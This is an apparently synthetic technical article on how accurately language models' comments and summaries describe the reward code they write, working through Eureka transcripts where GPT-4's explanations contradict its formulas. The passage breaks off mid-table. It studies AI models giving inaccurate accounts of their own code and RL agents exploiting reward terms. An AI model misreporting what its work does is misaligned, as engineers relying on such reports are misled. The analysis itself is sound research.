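# Accuracy of language models' explanations of the reward code they write

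## How language models write reward code and explain it

Large language models can write the reward functions that train robots and other reinforcement-learning agents. A reward function is code that gives an agent a number at each step, and training tries to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. Since 2023, several research groups have used models such as GPT-4 to write this code. The models also name the variables, comment the lines, summarise the finished function, interpret training results and describe what they changed since the last version. All of this text counts as explanation. An engineer can learn what a robot is being trained to do much faster from the explanation than from the code. But the papers that introduced these systems measured how well the robots performed, which doesn't show whether the explanations were accurate, because code can train a robot well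 even when its explanation is wrong.

### Rewards, terms and policies

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, give the standard formulation of reinforcement learning. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy is the learned rule by which it chooses, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return

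$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $T$ is the last step of the attempt and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) uses as its example a reward of the form $-w|h-\psi|$, where $h$ is the robot's current height, $\psi$ the desired height and $w$ a weight. If a four-legged robot should raise its body to 0.5 metres and the weight is 1, it receives −0.2 per step at 0.3 metres and 0 at 0.5 metres. This reward is dense because every small movement upwards increases it, which guides the robot from the start. A sparse reward would be 1 at the target height and 0 everywhere else, so a robot that begins by moving at random would receive almost nothing but zeros and have little to learn from.

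Most reward functions add up several named parts, or reward terms. Suppose the engineer adds a penalty for energy use to keep the robot from straining its motors. If the energy penalty for holding the body at full height exceeds 0.2 per step, the robot gets more reward by resting at 0.3 metres with its motors off. A term's effect on the robot's behaviour therefore depends on the other terms as well as on its own formula.

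Reward terms written by language models often put the measured quantity inside an exponential. For a robot hand that must turn an object, a typical term is $\exp(-20d)$, where $d$ measures how far the object is from its target orientation. The 20 is the temperature, which sets how sharply the term responds to $d$. At $d = 0.1$ the term equals about 0.14, compared with about 0.61 if the temperature were 5. Some functions divide by the temperature instead, so a larger value makes the response gentler, and a reader has to check the formula to know which convention it uses.

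During training, the agent receives only the number that the reward code returns. It doesn't receive the variable names or comments, so deleting every comment would not change the training.

### Eureka's loop

Writing reward functions by hand is slow. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. The paper's system, also called Eureka, automates the trial and error. Much of the later work builds on this system or uses it for comparison.

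Eureka starts from a short task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and source code from the environment, the program that simulates the robot and its surroundings. An automatic script trims the code to the part that defines what the agent observes, leaving out any existing reward function. The researchers also supply a task score (Ma and colleagues call it the fitness function), a separate measure of success that Eureka uses to rank candidate reward functions. For the running humanoid, the score is the distance gained from one step to the next. For a hand that turns an object to a series of target orientations, it is the number of consecutive successes.

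The prompt assigns the language model the role of a reward engineer and sets formatting rules. The function must return the total reward and a dictionary of the individual reward terms. Any term that is transformed, for example by an exponential, needs its own temperature parameter, which must be a named variable. The prompt contains no template for the reward or worked example of a good one.

The model then writes 16 candidate functions independently of one another. Some crash when run, but in every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 worked. Eureka trains a separate policy on each working candidate and keeps the candidate whose policy gets the highest task score.

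Next comes the reward reflection. The name suggests that the model is thinking over its work, but an automatic procedure assembles this text from the training records. It lists the value of every reward term, the task score and the length of the attempts at intervals during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. In a published example with a simulated hand, the only term, named `rotation_reward`, goes from 0.03 to 0.31 between the first two readings and then barely moves, while the success count climbs from 0 to 8.83. Fixed advice follows the numbers:

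- If success stays near zero, rewrite the whole function.
- If a term's values hardly change during training, change its scale or temperature, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

The prompt then tells the model to analyse each existing term in this way before it writes new code. When the researchers gave the model only the task score, without the term values, the average normalised score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

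The model then receives the best function and its reflection, and writes 16 new candidates from them. Earlier rounds drop out of the context, so the model revises the latest winner without seeing how it came about. The loop runs for five iterations and returns the best-scoring function overall. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search five times for each task, which makes 400 candidates per task and about 11,600 across their 29 tasks, far more than anyone would read.

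The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. The main experiments used gpt-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so the published transcripts show how one early model wrote and explained reward code. Models from 2026 may well write and explain it differently.

### Text2Reward and Language to Rewards

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also has a language model, mainly gpt-4-0314, write free-form dense reward code. Instead of trimmed source code, the model receives a compact description of the environment, written as Python classes with types and comments. It also receives a list of useful mathematical functions and, in some runs, a worked example that pairs an instruction for a similar task with reward code known to work. The system runs the new code and returns any error message to the model for repair, which cut the share of faulty functions from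 10% to nearly zero. This step catches code that crashes, but not code that runs and computes the wrong thing.

Text2Reward code can branch, for example by rewarding the approach to an object first and rewarding lifting only after the grasp. A comment on one of these rewards may be true during one stage of the task and false during another. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on Text2Reward code did about as well as or better than policies trained on expert-written rewards.

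After training, a person can optionally watch a video of the robot and describe in ordinary language what went wrong, and the model then revises the code. In one case, a simulated four-legged robot was instructed to lie down, but the instruction didn't specify which way up, and a sentence of feedback about its torso resolved the ambiguity. In the feedback experiments, the person saw the video and the learning curve "without any code". This allows people who cannot program to take part, which Xie and colleagues present as an advantage, but it also means that the person never compares the comments with the code they describe.

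Language to Rewards reverses the usual order by producing the explanation before the code. One call to GPT-4, the Motion Descriptor, describes the robot's movement by filling in a written template, choosing between listed options and supplying numbers. A second call, the Reward Coder, turns the description into calls to reward functions that engineers wrote beforehand. The model sets targets and weights but cannot invent a new formula. An optimiser then plans the robot's movements directly from the reward using model predictive control, so there is no policy to train. Yu and colleagues found that the written description helped. Without it, the Reward Coder's code for opening a drawer often included a reward for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle.

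When the functions are fixed, the model has less to misdescribe, but whoever wrote the functions has to describe them accurately and can also make mistakes. Ma and colleagues adapted Language to Rewards as a baseline and wrote their own descriptions of its functions for the prompt. One function gives a higher reward as two objects move apart. They correctly described the term as maximising the distance between the objects, but ended the description with "so they get closer to each other". The description of the neighbouring function, which minimises distance, ends the same way, so the phrase was probably copied.

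The baseline also shows that readable code doesn't guarantee good performance. For the running humanoid, it produced three calls that were easy to understand, which set a torso height of 1.1, a torso velocity of 3.6 and an angle to the target of 0. They scored 0.0 on a scale where 0 matches training directly on the task score and 1 matches the human experts' reward.

### Changes to the loop since 2023

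The first changes were mostly meant to reduce computation. In Sun and colleagues' system, CARD, the model writes one candidate reward function per iteration, compared with 16 in Eureka. After the first round, CARD applies the revised function to recorded attempts and checks whether the successful ones receive more reward per step than the failures. If too few do, it skips training and asks the model for another revision.

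More recent systems have replaced the human-made task score. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes a system that also works without environment source code. It reads a prose description of the robot and the goal, derives its own performance measures and ranks the candidates on them. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write reward functions with a term for each. After training, the model examines videos of the robot, gives each subtask a score between 0 and 1 and writes a reason for it. The system uses the average of these scores to choose which candidate to keep, and the model then revises the wording of the subtasks and the code. In other systems, a model also reviews the code.

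Lee and colleagues also ran Eureka's loop with a newer model, GPT-5. One task told a humanoid to walk up to a package, keep contact with it and push it to a goal. The policy trained on Eureka's reward threw the package there instead. Over four such whole-body tasks, Eureka had a higher success rate than the new system (0.52 against 0.42), but the new system's videos followed the instruction more closely (0.70 against 0.47). Another language model, GPT-4.1, rated how closely the videos followed the instruction, so the accuracy of those ratings depends on how well it judges video. Still, a thrown package is hard to mistake for a pushed one, and the task score could not distinguish between them.

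### Five kinds of explanation

The text that accompanies reward code varies in where it appears and whether it was requested. Eureka is the best case to study because Ma and colleagues published their full prompts and unedited transcripts.

| Kind of explanation | Position | What Eureka's prompts require |
|---|---|---|
| Variable names | Inside the code, just before the formula they label | A name for each temperature parameter and each reward term |
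| Comments | Inside the code, above a line or at its end | Nothing |
| Summaries | After the code | Nothing |
| Readings of training results | Before the new code, from the second iteration on | An analysis of each existing term |
| Descriptions of changes | Before, inside or after the new code | Nothing |

Names matter more than the other kinds of explanation because the reward reflection uses them as labels. When the model reads that `rotation_reward` stayed near 0.3, the name is the only information in the reflection about what that number measures. The prompt requires a name but doesn't require it to be informative, so `x1` would be acceptable.

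Comments are also returned with the code, because they are part of the function that the model revises. Some are plain headings, while others state a purpose, like the one in the humanoid code that describes a reward for "maintaining upright posture". That is a claim about what the robot will do, which is harder to verify than a heading.

Eureka does not prompt the model for a summary after the code, but the model often writes one. In the humanoid transcript, it describes the posture term as the exponential of the torso height divided by a temperature parameter, which is what the code computes. The model also says the term encourages staying upright, which is a prediction about the term's effect rather than a restatement of its formula.

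Eureka requires only one kind of running prose from the model, an analysis of training results. In the humanoid transcript, the model concludes that a term named `track_reward` was contributing nothing, since all its values were 0, and discards it. However, this requirement appears only in the prompt. Eureka needs working code and a dictionary of terms to continue, but it does not check whether the model analysed every term, or analysed any of them correctly.

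A model may describe a change in several places, such as in a plan, beside the altered line and again at the end. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a comment beside a distance weight of −0.1 reads "Reduced impact to allow other rewards to play a role". A reader needs the previous version of the code to check that the impact was reduced, and the sizes of the other terms to check that they can play a role. The sample code from Lee and colleagues labels its revisions "Modification", which makes them easy to find.

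A language model produces text in order, each piece depending on what came before, so an explanation's position affects how it can go wrong. A reading or plan written before the code can influence it, and the typical risk is that the code does not carry out the plan. A summary written afterwards cannot have influenced the code. The model can draw on the finished function when writing the summary, so the errors are in describing the code. Language to Rewards puts a motion description before the code to shape it, and its Reward Coder solved fewer tasks without one.

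### Selection on the task score

Eureka chooses among its 16 candidates only by the task score of the trained policy, so nothing in the loop rewards correct explanations. Suppose two candidates had identical code, but one had correct comments and the other had comments that described the opposite of what the code does. They would get the same score, apart from random variation in training, and be equally likely to be chosen.

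A wrong comment in the winning function could still do damage later, because the model reads it in the next iteration and may revise the function badly as a result. Choosing among the 16 new candidates does not select against the comment, since they all start from it. Choosing among the repeated searches might. If wrong comments led to bad revisions in one search, that search would tend to finish with a lower score than the others and lose to them. This would be a weak and indirect pressure towards accuracy, and Ma and colleagues did not test for it.

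Methods that replace the task score with other feedback do not obviously check the explanations either. CARD tests the code on recorded attempts and examines the rewards it returns. Text2Reward users respond to a video. The Reward Design Agent comes closest to checking explanations, because it compares the text of each subtask with what the robot does on screen, and its sample code repeats the subtasks as comments above the reward terms. A low score from this comparison can show that the robot's behaviour does not match a subtask. It does not show that the comment is wrong, since the term may compute exactly what the comment describes while another term outweighs it.

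The researchers present readability as a reason to prefer reward code to a learned neural-network reward. Xie and colleagues call their reward code highly interpretable, and Ma and colleagues describe human-written reward functions as often less interpretable than Eureka's. Neither group tested whether someone reading the names and comments would understand the function correctly. To find out how much Eureka's rewards differed from human ones, Ma and colleagues computed both on the same training data and measured the correlation between the values. They did not compare the text because, they noted, programs can look different and do the same thing.

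## What it means for an explanation to match a reward term

An explanation of a reward term is inaccurate if it misdescribes the code, and unfaithful if it misreports why the model wrote that code. Identifying each failure requires different evidence, though people often confuse them.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

The term "faithfulness" comes from research on explaining the outputs of neural networks. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), distinguishes faithfulness from giving a correct argument for the task.

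Suppose a model penalises the squared speed of a robot's joints and adds the comment "penalises fast joint movement, to spare the motors". The formula penalises fast joint movement, and slower joints strain the motors less. But suppose the model would have written the same line for a simulated robot whose motors cannot wear out, because most walking rewards in its training data include such a penalty. The comment then describes the code accurately but is unfaithful to the model's reason for writing it.

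An explanation can also be faithful but wrong. Suppose the model writes `exp(-abs(obs[0] - 0.5))` and explains that `obs[0]` is the torso height, so the term is largest when the torso is at 0.5 metres. The explanation is faithful if the model chose `obs[0]` because it took that entry for the height. But if the environment stores the robot's horizontal position there, the explanation is wrong, and the code gives the most reward when the robot's horizontal position is 0.5 metres.

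To check either comment, a reader needs the formula and the environment's definition of its inputs. Checking a claim about the robot's eventual behaviour also requires some training runs. None of this requires access to the language model, and the check would be the same if a person had written the code.

Faithfulness is much harder to check. Nobody can directly observe what led the model to write a line, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains. One test of the motor comment would be to state in the prompt that the motors cannot wear out and see whether the penalty disappears. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests are unreliable for language models because the same prompt can produce different outputs, a missing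 comma can change the answer, and the model may ignore the altered input and rely on what it learned in training.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement to evaluate whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, since people who could see that reasoning would not need the explanation. People can judge whether an explanation of reward code is accurate if they read the code, but if they read only the explanation, they are rating its plausibility.

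An engineer deciding whether to train a robot on the code mainly needs the explanation to be accurate. Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the model will write next. For example, if protecting the motors wasn't the model's reason for adding a penalty, telling it that the motors are indestructible may not make it remove the penalty.

### Three levels of computed effect

Even with faithfulness set aside, "what the term does" can mean several things. Write the total reward as

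$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the value of term $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. At the first level is the term's own value: which input it uses, whether it rises or falls with that input, what range it covers and under what condition it applies. The next level is its marginal contribution to $R$. Removing the term lowers $R$ by $w_i r_i$, but for the agent's choices what matters is how much that amount differs between one way of behaving and another, compared with the differences in the other terms.

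The third level is the term's effect on the trained policy, which is the behaviour with the term minus the behaviour without it:

$$\Delta_i = B(\pi_R) - B(\pi_{R - w_i r_i}).$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the policy trained on the full reward, $\pi_{R - w_i r_i}$ is the policy trained after deleting the term, and $B$ is some measurement of behaviour, such as average speed or number of falls. Training involves chance, so each policy needs several training runs.

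An invented example shows how the levels come apart. A robot carries a tray, and its reward is

$$R = v + 0.1\,e^{-2\theta},$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second and $\theta$ is the size of the tray's tilt in radians. The comment on the second term reads "keep the tray level". Suppose the robot can move in three ways:

| Way of moving | Speed | Tilt | Tray term's own value | Its contribution to $R$ | Total reward |
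|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.819 | 0.082 | 1.082 |
| Fast | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.037 | 2.037 |
| Fast but steadier | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.549 | 0.055 | 2.055 |

The comment is true of the tray term alone, which is highest when the tray is most nearly level, but not of the total reward. Moving fast instead of carefully lowers the reward from the tray term by 0.045 and raises the reward from speed by 1.0, so the total is higher when the robot moves fast and tilts the tray. Careful movement would give the higher total only if the tray term's weight exceeded 2.2, about 22 times its present value.

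The term could still affect what the robot learns. Without it, both fast ways of moving earn exactly 2.0, so training could settle on either. The term makes the steadier one earn 0.018 more than the other, which might reduce the trained robot's tilt from 0.5 to 0.3, although a margin that small could also disappear in training noise.

A term can also make up most of the total reward without affecting which policy is best. If every attempt lasts exactly 100 steps, a bonus of 10 per step adds 1,000 points to every policy's total (ignoring discounting). If falling over ends the attempt early, the same line of code strongly rewards staying upright, so a reader can't tell the term's effect from that line alone.

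Jeon, Heim and colleagues ran a comparison of this type in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, using a simulated humanoid and human-written rewards. Their basic reward favoured matching commanded velocities and penalised high torque, among other things. They trained ten policies on this reward alone and ten more after adding terms for torso orientation, body height and leg position. With the basic reward alone, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, and the added terms corrected this. Because they added all three terms at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one.

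Jeon and colleagues also tested the terms one at a time, at weights from a tenth to ten times the tuned value. Rewarding a fixed, upright torso was particularly harmful to the basic reward, because a running body naturally leans and sways. A comment like "encourages upright posture for better running" would correctly describe what that term rewards, but at high weights it would be wrong to say that the term improves running.

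### Terms that change the learning but not the optimum

Some terms are meant only to help the agent learn. Adding them is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

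Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions leading to a goal. Every move loses 1 point, except the last, which earns 100. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a forward move earns 2 points in total and a backward move still loses 1. An agent can then gain 1 point per round trip by moving back and forth indefinitely, which without discounting earns more than finishing. "Rewards progress towards the goal" accurately describes the bonus, but the best policy never reaches the goal.

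The repair is to charge for moving back exactly what moving forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this in general. Assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example the potentials of the four positions before the goal are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now costs 4, and the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

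The general argument is a cancellation. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the shaping rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent receives each intermediate potential on arriving in a state and gives it back on leaving, so the total added reward depends only on the first and last states. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the last state's potential drops out if the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, or if the task continues forever with a bounded potential and $\gamma$ below 1. Every policy starting from the same state then gets the same total added reward, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward may change which policy is best unless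 more is known about the task.

Shaping affects learning. Klassen points out that learning would be easy if $\Phi(s)$ equalled the highest return obtainable from $s$, because every state would then be worth 0 under the shaped reward and the agent could choose well by comparing immediate rewards. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping produces the same updates as giving the agent different initial estimates of how good each action is. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence holds for agents that store their estimates in a table and does not automatically extend to neural networks.

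This makes "encourages" ambiguous. Suppose a robot must open a drawer, and a reward term's potential is the negative distance from its hand to the handle. The comment reads "encourages the hand to approach the handle". This is true during learning, because moving closer earns immediate reward. But it is false of the optimal policy if the quickest way to open the drawer is to hook its lower edge, since hooking the edge is then optimal with or without the term. A potential with the wrong sign would draw the hand away from the handle early in training, but it would not change the optimal policy either.

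The separation is less clean in practice. Jeon and colleagues used the same height formula, with a target of 0.60 metres, both directly and as a potential. The robot's average height was 0.596 metres with the direct reward and 0.639 metres with the potential, which suggests that the potential pulled it less strongly towards the target. The comparison isn't exact, because they tuned the weights separately (2 for the direct version and 1 for the potential). They also set $\gamma$ to 1 inside the shaping term, because discounting there made training unstable, so the theorem no longer strictly applied. The robot learned only marginally faster with the potential than with the direct reward.

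The theorem applies to little of the reward code that language models write. Bahrpeyma classes generated reward programs as replacements for the task reward, so there is no original task for the guarantee to apply to. If someone wrote a term in such a program as a potential difference, it would still leave the optimum of the other terms unchanged.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to the theorem, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote extra rewards for grid-world puzzles where an agent might have to fetch a key and open a door. A one-time bonus of 0.2 for first picking up the key resembles a potential that rises by 0.2 at that moment and stays there, though only approximately, partly because the code ignores discounting. A bonus given on every step can let the agent collect more reward by prolonging an attempt than by finishing it. An explanation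 such as "encourages the agent to hold the key" could describe either bonus, but only the per-step bonus gives the agent a reason to keep holding the key and never reach the door.

### Sorting claims by what would refute them

One sentence of explanation often contains several claims. "Promotes smooth delivery by penalising tray tilt" names a variable, gives a direction and predicts a behaviour. If the prediction fails and the rest is correct, scoring the whole sentence as right or wrong throws information away. It is better to score each claim against the evidence that could refute it. For the tray term, the claims might be:

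| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Variable used | "Depends on the tray's tilt" | The environment's definition of $\theta$ as something else, such as the robot's heading |
| Direction | "Higher when the tray is more level" | Two states in which the more tilted tray gets the higher value |
| Range | "Between 0 and 1" | One possible state with a value outside the range |
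| Relative importance | "The main incentive" | Larger differences in another weighted term between the available behaviours |
| Predicted behaviour | "Stops the robot spilling drinks" | As many spills with the term as without it, over repeated training runs |
| What was changed | "Doubled the weight on tilt" | The previous version of the code |

The claims are less independent than they look in the table. The tray example defined $\theta$ as the size of the tilt. If the code used a signed angle in the same formula, a tilt of −0.5 radians would give $e^{1}$, or about 2.7. That value would make the claim about range false. It would also make the claim about direction false, because the tray would earn more by tipping one way than by staying level.

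Claims about changes can also be true only in a narrow sense. Suppose a revision raises the tray weight from 0.1 to 0.2 and the speed weight from 1 to 3. An explanation that says the revision "doubled the weight on tilt" is correct, but one that says it "made a level tray more important" is wrong, because the tray term now counts for less relative to speed than before.

A single counterexample disproves a claim about a reward term's range, but it may come from a state that the robot never reaches. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar problem with faithfulness. Because an explanation simplifies what it explains, a determined critic can nearly always find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than declaring one method after another unfaithful. For reward code, a scorer could record how often a claim fails over the states that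 occur in training, so that a range that fails in one state in a million isn't treated the same as a reversed sign.

### Vague claims and omissions

Much of what models write about reward terms is too vague to refute. For example, "encourages stability" might mean that the robot rarely falls, that its torso sways little or that it recovers from a push. "Encourages" might refer to the term's own value, the total reward or the trained policy. Together these give nine readings, some of which can be true of a term while others are false.

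A claim that a reward term encourages stability may have no definite truth value unless "stability" is defined. Jeon and colleagues write that the robot's legs probably turned inward in their experiment because this posture made it more stable from side to side, which helped it avoid early falls in training. But the same policies often failed in fast turns. The reward terms that straightened the legs therefore encouraged stability if it means getting through a turn, but perhaps not if it means resistance to tipping sideways.

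A scorer who accepts any reading that makes a vague claim true will therefore find fewer mismatches than one who insists on the strictest reading. Leaving vague claims out would favour a model that writes nothing specific enough to be wrong. It is probably fairest to count them separately, report that count next to the error rate, and decide which readings to accept before anyone looks at the code.

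An explanation can also mislead by omission, even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a term has the comment "rewards the hand for approaching the cup", but the code gives this reward only within 10 centimetres of the cup. The comment is true, but a reader would reasonably assume that the term guides the hand from anywhere in the room, and would then look elsewhere for the fault when the robot never starts reaching. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) addresses this type of error, in which users infer incorrect information that the explanation never conveyed.

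Every comment leaves out most of what is true of the code, so a scorer can't count all omissions as mistakes. One workable rule is to count an omission as a mistake when it leads readers to a wrong prediction that the missing fact would have corrected. In the cup example, a scorer could ask readers what reward the term returns at 50 centimetres. Readers with only the comment would probably expect some reward there, but the code returns none.

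## Terms that compute something other than what their comments say

The transcripts that Ma and colleagues published contain several reward terms, all written by GPT-4 in 2023, whose formulas do something different from what GPT-4 wrote about them. Most of the examples below come from one task, in which a simulated five-fingered hand, the Shadow Hand, must turn an object to one target orientation after another. Ma and colleagues don't discuss the errors, but readers can see them by putting numbers into the printed formulas. Measuring how much the errors affected the hand would take new training runs.

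*SemOPT* (2026), which concerns models that turn word problems into optimisation code, calls such cases semantic errors. The program runs and returns a number, but does not implement what the description asked for. A syntactic error, by contrast, stops the program or makes its output unusable, so it shows up as soon as someone runs the code. Every function discussed here ran, and Eureka had no way to detect that anything was wrong.

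### The angular-velocity penalty

In the first round of one search, GPT-4 wrote a reward whose only term was for matching the target orientation. After reading the training results, it proposed adding "a penalty for large angular velocities, to reinforce stable spinning behavior". Angular velocity is how fast the object turns. In the summary that followed the new code, GPT-4 repeated that the function penalises turning speeds above a threshold.

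The threshold is 5, presumably in radians per second, which is about 0.8 turns per second. At or below that speed the penalty is zero. For any speed $s$ above it, the code subtracts

$$P(s) = e^{-10(s-5)}.$$

The exponent becomes more negative as the object speeds up, so the penalty shrinks. The formula in the last column, which is 1 minus the one in the code, would fit the description.

| Speed | Penalty in the code | $1 - e^{-10(s-5)}$ |
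|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.01 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 5.1 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 6 | 0.000045 | 0.999955 |

The penalty for turning the object too fast is largest just above the speed limit and falls to almost nothing at much higher speeds. If the object is turning at 5.1, the hand can avoid the penalty by slowing it to 5 or speeding it up to 6, and the two rewards differ by less than 0.0001.

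Anyone who reads in the summary about a penalty for large angular velocities will expect it to increase with speed, but this exponential term shrinks toward zero. One could defend the summary in exact arithmetic, where the term never quite reaches zero and every speed above 5 therefore incurs some penalty. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default in PyTorch, subtracting the penalty from a reward of 0.3 no longer changes the result once the speed passes about 6.8.

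The variable `angvel_penalty_temp` sets how quickly the penalty decays, but GPT-4 also wrote that it scales the penalty. If an engineer saw the object spinning too fast and raised this number from 10 to 20 to make the penalty stronger, the penalty at a speed of 5.1 would fall from 0.368 to 0.135.

The task description mentioned only spinning the object to a target orientation, so GPT-4's text is the only record of what this penalty was for. Without that text, a reader could not tell whether the shrinking penalty was a mistake or a deliberate way of discouraging speeds just above 5.

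The same formula appears in a figure in the paper's main text that illustrates how Eureka improves its rewards. The threshold there is 0.5, the temperature 5 and the weight 0.2, so the code subtracts about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. The figure may come from the same search, so it's safer not to count it as an independent case. The figure also shows a sign error that a revision fixed. An early version of a term called `distance_reward` adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the total, which rewards the hand for moving its fingers away from the object. The revised version puts the distance into a decreasing exponential. Ma and colleagues label this edit a change of functional form.

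### Why the higher score proves little

The function with the penalty scored 10.43 consecutive successes, up from 9.29. It would be natural to conclude that the penalty had worked.

However, the two functions are nearly identical. They share the same orientation term, and the penalty drops below 0.01 once the speed reaches about 5.5. Unless the object often turned at speeds between 5 and 5.5, the second score is close to what Eureka would have got by retraining on the first function with a different random seed. How often the penalty applied is unknown, because the transcript ends before it would have listed the penalty's values during training.

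Chance could easily explain a difference of this size. Ma and colleagues trained each intermediate candidate only once, and the reported score is the highest value reached during that run. In the first run, the success count was still rising by about 1 per reading when training stopped. The gain of 1.14 is roughly one more reading's progress, so a run that started improving slightly sooner would show it too. Both scores also come from the best of up to 16 candidates, which favours lucky runs. Ma and colleagues chose the transcript to illustrate targeted editing, so they were unlikely to print a round in which the score fell.

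Such comparisons can be noisy. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open a cabinet drawer, which is also one of Eureka's tasks. Eight runs used the main reward throughout, and another eight began with an easier reward and then switched. Average peak success was 0.215 in the first group and 0.389 in the second, but results varied so much between runs that Wu and colleagues declined to claim a broad advantage. They also found that peak scores, which Eureka reports too, can be misleading, since the first group's final success averaged only 0.022.

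Repeated runs might show that the penalty in the code raises the score, but the summary would still describe a different formula. Testing whether the penalty GPT-4 described would help would require writing it and training on it. Finding the mismatch takes much less work, since a script could catch it by evaluating the term at increasing speeds, without any training.

### The temperature that the code never reads

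GPT-4 wrote in its summary of the first-round function that the orientation reward is "scaled by a temperature parameter (rotation_temp)". The relevant lines, leaving out the rest of the function, are:

```
rotation_reward = torch.exp(-20 * rot_diff)
# Scaling factor for the rotation reward
rotation_temp = 20.0
```

The 20 in the first line is a fixed number. The variable `rotation_temp` comes into existence only afterwards, and no later line uses it.

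The summary is mistaken about what controls the reward, since changing `rotation_temp` to 5 leaves every reward the same. A reader who checks the reward's values against the summary will not find this error, because the two numbers happen to agree.

This could waste a whole round of Eureka's search. If GPT-4 had followed Eureka's standard advice on terms that barely change and edited `rotation_temp`, it would have submitted a function that computed the same reward, and any change in score in the next reward reflection would have seemed to come from an edit that did nothing. In this transcript, GPT-4 left the term alone and copied both the fixed 20 and the unused variable into the second round.

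The figure in the main part of the paper shows a version of the same term that does use its temperature. In that version, raising the temperature from 20 to 30 reduces the reward from 0.135 to 0.050 when the difference is 0.1.

The first-round function has the named temperature variable that Eureka's prompt requires, but the exponential doesn't use it. Ordinary code checkers flag unused variables, so this is probably the easiest of the errors to catch automatically.

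### A distance that is not a distance

The orientation terms contain a less obvious mistake, which depends on how simulators store rotations as quaternions. A quaternion describes an orientation with four numbers. For a turn through an angle $\theta$ about some axis, one number is $\cos(\theta/2)$ and the other three are the unit vector along the axis multiplied by $\sin(\theta/2)$. Adding a full turn to $\theta$ leaves the orientation unchanged but reverses the sign of all four numbers, so every orientation has two quaternions, $q$ and $-q$.

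GPT-4's functions compare the object's orientation with its target by taking the dot product, $x$, of their quaternions. This equals $\cos(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle of the rotation from one orientation to the other. The orientations match when $x$ is 1 or $-1$, because a quaternion and its negative represent the same orientation. They are farthest apart, at half a turn, when $x$ is 0. A sensible measure of distance must therefore treat 1 and $-1$ alike, as $1 - |x|$ does.

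The first-round function uses $|x - 1|/2$, which GPT-4 described as the difference between the object's rotation and the target rotation. This term is 0 at $x = 1$ and reaches its maximum of 1 at $x = -1$, even though both values mean the object is exactly on target. The same orientation can therefore receive a reward of 1 or of about two billionths, depending on the sign of the object's quaternion.

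In a separate appendix, Ma and colleagues print a Shadow Hand reward from another search, where GPT-4 attempted the same comparison differently:

```
q_dist = torch.min(q_dist, 1 - q_dist) # Make sure the q_dist is in the range [0, 1]
```

Before this line, `q_dist` is just $x$. The line replaces it with whichever is smaller, $x$ or $1 - x$. The two are equal at 0.5, so the result can never exceed 0.5, and since $x$ can be as low as $-1$, so can the result. The true range is $-1$ to 0.5, not 0 to 1. The function then multiplies the result by $-0.5$ and takes the exponential:

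| $x$ | Angle from target | $\min(x, 1-x)$ | Orientation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 0 | 1.00 |
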